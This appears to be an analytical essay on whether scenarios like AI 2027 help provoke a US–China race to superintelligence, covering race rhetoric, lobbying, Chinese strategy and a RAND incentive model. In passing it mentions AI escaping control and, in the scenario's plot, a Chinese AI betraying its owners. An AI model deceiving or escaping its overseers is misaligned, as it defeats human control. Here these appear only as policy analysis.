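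## Whether race scenarios help to bring the race about

A leader who believes that a rival is racing has more reason to race, so a story that spreads this belief might help to cause the race it describes. Critics have made this charge against *AI 2027* and similar works. It has five steps, and each needs its own evidence:

1. A scenario presents a US–China race to superintelligence as given. The text alone can show this.
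2. Officials adopt that view. They would need to have thought differently before, or to repeat ideas they could hardly have found elsewhere.
3. They act on it, for example by refusing a treaty or funding a crash programme that they would otherwise have turned down.
4. Beijing notices and responds. Chinese plans or budgets would have to change because of what the Americans did.
5. The race becomes real, with both governments, and not only companies, trying to reach superintelligence first.

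### Race talk before the scenarios

Talk of an AI arms race began partly as a warning. CNAS (2021) quotes a 2015 open letter in which AI researchers asked whether humanity would start such a race or prevent it. Both critics and supporters of military AI later used the phrase. In 2017, Vladimir Putin said that the nation leading in AI would rule the world, and China set a goal of leading by 2030.

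In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh treated talk of an AI race and the race itself as separate dangers. They warned that developers might cut corners on safety and that conflict might become more likely, and they looked for ways of describing the rush to build AI that would encourage cooperation. The paper shared the best-paper award at its conference, so AI researchers had heard the warning seven years before *AI 2027*. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) similarly argued that the arms-race story was mistaken and created new risks.

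American officials and companies kept using the story. In 2018 Michael Griffin, a senior Pentagon official, said there might be an AI arms race but that the United States was "not yet in it". By 2020 the US Air Force's chief buyer was warning of a "digital arms race with China". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the companies' role. Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had an AGI Manhattan Project and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

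Alexandr Wang and Eric Schmidt, two of the most active promoters of the race, also helped to write *Superintelligence Strategy*, the March 2025 paper that sets out MAIM and warns that an American crash programme would provoke China. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Schmidt had chaired a national commission that warned about China in 2021.

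*AI 2027* appeared the following month, nearly eight years after China published its plan and two and a half years after Washington imposed broad controls on chip sales to China. It could have strengthened the belief in a race or added a storyline to it, but it cannot have started that belief. The same is true of Aschenbrenner's essay, published in June 2024.

### From race talk to policy

The chip controls of October 2022 are the best evidence that ideas about AGI changed a decision. According to Transformer, the Biden administration acted partly because it feared that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Several of the people behind the controls had worked together at a think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or in the White House science office, and one had researched existential risk at Oxford. After ChatGPT's release, senior officials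 worried more that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly and give its owner lasting power. *AI 2027* rests on the same premises, but those ideas had already reached the White House through reports, grants and appointments. Washington also had an ordinary military reason to deny China advanced chips, so AGI was probably not the whole motive.

The Trump administration kept the word "race" but changed its meaning, so an official's use of the word shows little about what the official will do. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. David Sacks, then the president's chief adviser on AI, defined winning as having the world run on American technology. On that view, selling chips abroad helps win the race, whereas Biden's officials thought withholding them did. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites Washington's decision to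 let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China as a sign that the US has not consistently raced.

Lobbyists have cited the race with China to argue against regulation. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records members of both parties repeating the theme at a Senate hearing in May 2025. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses often invoked rivalry between countries. One chief executive instead warned against state regulation like Beijing's.

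This lobbying did not always work, even though the race argument was in common use. Lawfare describes a campaign for a moratorium on state AI laws that ran advertisements saying China must not "get the upper hand". The Senate rejected such a moratorium by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025.

The companies' stake in the argument is a reason to be suspicious of it but does not refute it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares the companies with earlier groups that exaggerated foreign threats, had privileged information and stood to gain from competitive policies. There are also fewer critics than there seem to be, because Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the 2018 paper, the research behind Transformer's article and an essay in The Wire China. These works therefore do not independently confirm one another.

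### Official readers of *AI 2027*

In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, and that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

Vance's answer reflects only part of the story, in which Beijing is the side that keeps asking for restraint. But the slowdown ending supports him on one point, since the United States loses its lead by slowing down without an agreement.

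Some readers complained that AI 2027 works better as a warning about China than about unsafe AI. In the slowdown ending, the American AI serves its owners and the Chinese AI betrays Beijing, so beating China and keeping AI safe look like the same goal. Others answered that the outcome depends on which side solves alignment, and that China would win if it slowed down and the United States did not. The second reading is closer to the plot. Still, Kokotajlo and colleagues made the only trustworthy superintelligence American, and a hurried reader could easily take the story as a warning about China.

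Vance's remark shows that he read *AI 2027* but not that it changed his mind. His worry about China was already common in Washington, so he could have given the same answer without reading it. A change of mind would be easier to show if he had earlier dismissed the idea of AI escaping control, or had later argued for a policy that the story suggests. The administration's AI Action Plan, published two months after the interview, favours fast construction, fewer rules and wide exports of American technology. It proposes neither a single national project nor a slowdown, so little in it can be attributed to *AI 2027*.

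The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission endorsed a race to AGI in November 2024, when it recommended a Manhattan Project. It could not have relied on *AI 2027* or *Superintelligence Strategy*, which had not yet appeared. Aschenbrenner's essay had been out for five months and might have influenced the recommendation, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

Many Chinese-language reports on *AI 2027* reportedly concentrated on the technical path to human-level AI and left out the contest between the United States and China. Some omitted the Chinese company's shortage of compute and the theft of American model weights. Readers of these reports would have learned little about a race, though officials in Beijing could read the original.

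### Whether China is racing

The charge that race scenarios help bring the race about holds only if China starts racing, or races harder, in response to American behaviour. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a Chinese drive for superintelligence and lasting dominance was constructed almost entirely by American-linked actors. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument, that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win and that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

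China's published plans support this. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, the government's most comprehensive AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and aims to spread AI through industry. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that most of the influential policy advisers in Beijing doubt that AGI is imminent. A secret programme would not appear in a published plan, but it would need enormous compute, and outsiders have seen no sign of the government gathering chips in one place.

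Chinese companies' ambitions give more support to the idea of a race. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want to build AGI, though with far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion when Transformer published its article, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Lowy Institute describes Chinese laboratories as "doggedly in pursuit" of American models.

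The competition in weapons does not depend on AGI. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, expects Chinese manufacturers to make 8 to 15 million drones in 2026, while the Pentagon was aiming for 300,000 by 2027. The Chinese total includes civilian drones, so the comparison exaggerates the military gap, but factories that make civilian drones can often make military ones. Ferguson also thinks that a pause in AI development or a ban on lethal drones could not work, because software and training data are easy to hide.

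The disagreement is partly about which race people mean. Hoover Institution (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a few companies and one between the superpowers, and CNAS (2026) plans for a phase in which both states pursue AGI. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition is real but questions whether there is a finish line that gives the winner a permanent advantage. China is competing hard in models, chips and drones, but the public evidence does not show its government racing to superintelligence, which *AI 2027* depicts it doing by mid-2026.

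Some evidence suggests that American policy has pushed China towards a race. Hass (2026), in *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*, reports that Chinese policymakers now have reason to redouble their efforts to make all their own chips. The first line of the AI Action Plan says that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance". Samm Sacks, an American China specialist, was in Shanghai when the plan came out, and a Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety rules. This is only one person's remark, but it describes the mechanism that critics fear.

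In both cases China was reacting to what the American government did or published, and no scenario was involved. The exchange did not clearly begin in Washington, either. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China published its plan, and Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* argues that both governments' public statements and national plans reinforced the rivalry.

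### When a belief can tip the balance

The RAND race model by Abraham and colleagues shows when a change of belief would matter. With the earlier numbers, hurrying adds 16 to a country's average prize, whatever its rival does. Suppose both countries lose 25 from unsafe AI if either hurries.

A country that hurries causes the loss only if its rival would have been careful, because otherwise the loss happens anyway. It therefore gains from hurrying if 16 is more than 25 times the chance that the rival is careful, which is true when the rival is more than 36 percent likely to hurry.

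| Loss from unsafe AI | A country gains by hurrying if it thinks its rival will hurry with a chance of |
|---|---|
| 10 | Any, even zero |
| 25 | More than 36% |
| 40 | More than 60% |

With a loss of 25, a story that raises an official's estimate from 30 to 40 percent leads the official to hurry instead of being cautious. A story that raises it from 50 to 60 percent changes nothing, because the official already wanted to hurry. If the loss is only 10, both countries race whatever they believe about each other, so the charge that scenarios help to bring the race about fails. AI Impacts makes a related distinction between people who are racing and people whose incentives make racing their best selfish choice.

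*AI 2027* affects both numbers. It depicts China as racing, which makes haste more attractive, and warns that haste could kill everyone, which makes it less attractive. A reader who concludes that China is 50 percent likely to race should hurry if the loss is 25 and hold back if it is 40. The story could therefore slow the race or speed it up, depending on which half readers believe. Vance's answer to Douthat focused on China.

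### Warnings, silence and an alternative

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* as a warning. Kokotajlo has said that it portrays an incompetent government swayed by corporate lobbyists, not a model to follow. This answers an accusation of bad faith, but the criticism is about how the scenario affects what readers do. *AI 2040* is a better answer because it gives officials an agreement to consider, but it came out 15 months later, and someone who read *AI 2027* in 2025 may never have read it.

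Another reply is that withholding these stories would not stop a race, because companies were invoking China long before the stories appeared and would have gone on doing so. This is a convincing defence of publishing, but a weaker defence of any particular plot. An author who wants to warn about unsafe AI could write about two American companies, which would be closer to the race that Ó hÉigeartaigh describes.

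*Counter considerations on AI arms races* examines the bolder reply that China would race whatever the United States did, so Washington loses nothing by racing. The article notes that advocates make this argument more often than they argue that racing would be worth provoking China. The evidence on China does not support the claim for superintelligence, though it fits drones and chips much better.

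A scenario meant as a warning could also raise the risk of war if officials believe it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them careless about losing control of AI but also less likely to start a war to stop a rival from building it. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* likewise dismisses *AI 2027* as "speculative science fiction". A scenario that persuaded a government to take superintelligence seriously would make that government more careful about losing control, but also more willing to start such a war.

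Exercises can push players toward confrontation or cooperation. In RAND's games, players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead wanted aggressive steps against China, while players facing a rogue AI wanted a back channel to Beijing. Outside the games, years of race talk did not stop Trump and Xi from agreeing in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents.

Researchers have studied the stories people tell about AI more than the effects of any one story. Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* compares three groups, which stress extinction, acceleration and critical scholarship, and examines how their competing accounts shape regulation. Such work can show which accounts officials favour, but it is poorly suited to isolating the effect of one scenario. Surveys of *Intelligence Rising* players before and after a game come closer, but without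 a comparison group, a change in answers might come from spending time with the other players or wanting to please the organisers.

An experiment could separate these effects. Researchers could randomly assign people to read *AI 2027*, the same story with an American company in China's place, *AI 2040*, or an unrelated text. They would then ask, right away and again some months later, how likely China is to race, how dangerous it is to rush, and whether the United States should speed up. To reliably detect a rise from 30 to 40 percent in support for speeding up, a study would need about 360 readers in each group. Researchers could easily recruit that many members of the public but not that many people who advise presidents, and the public's reactions may not predict theirs.
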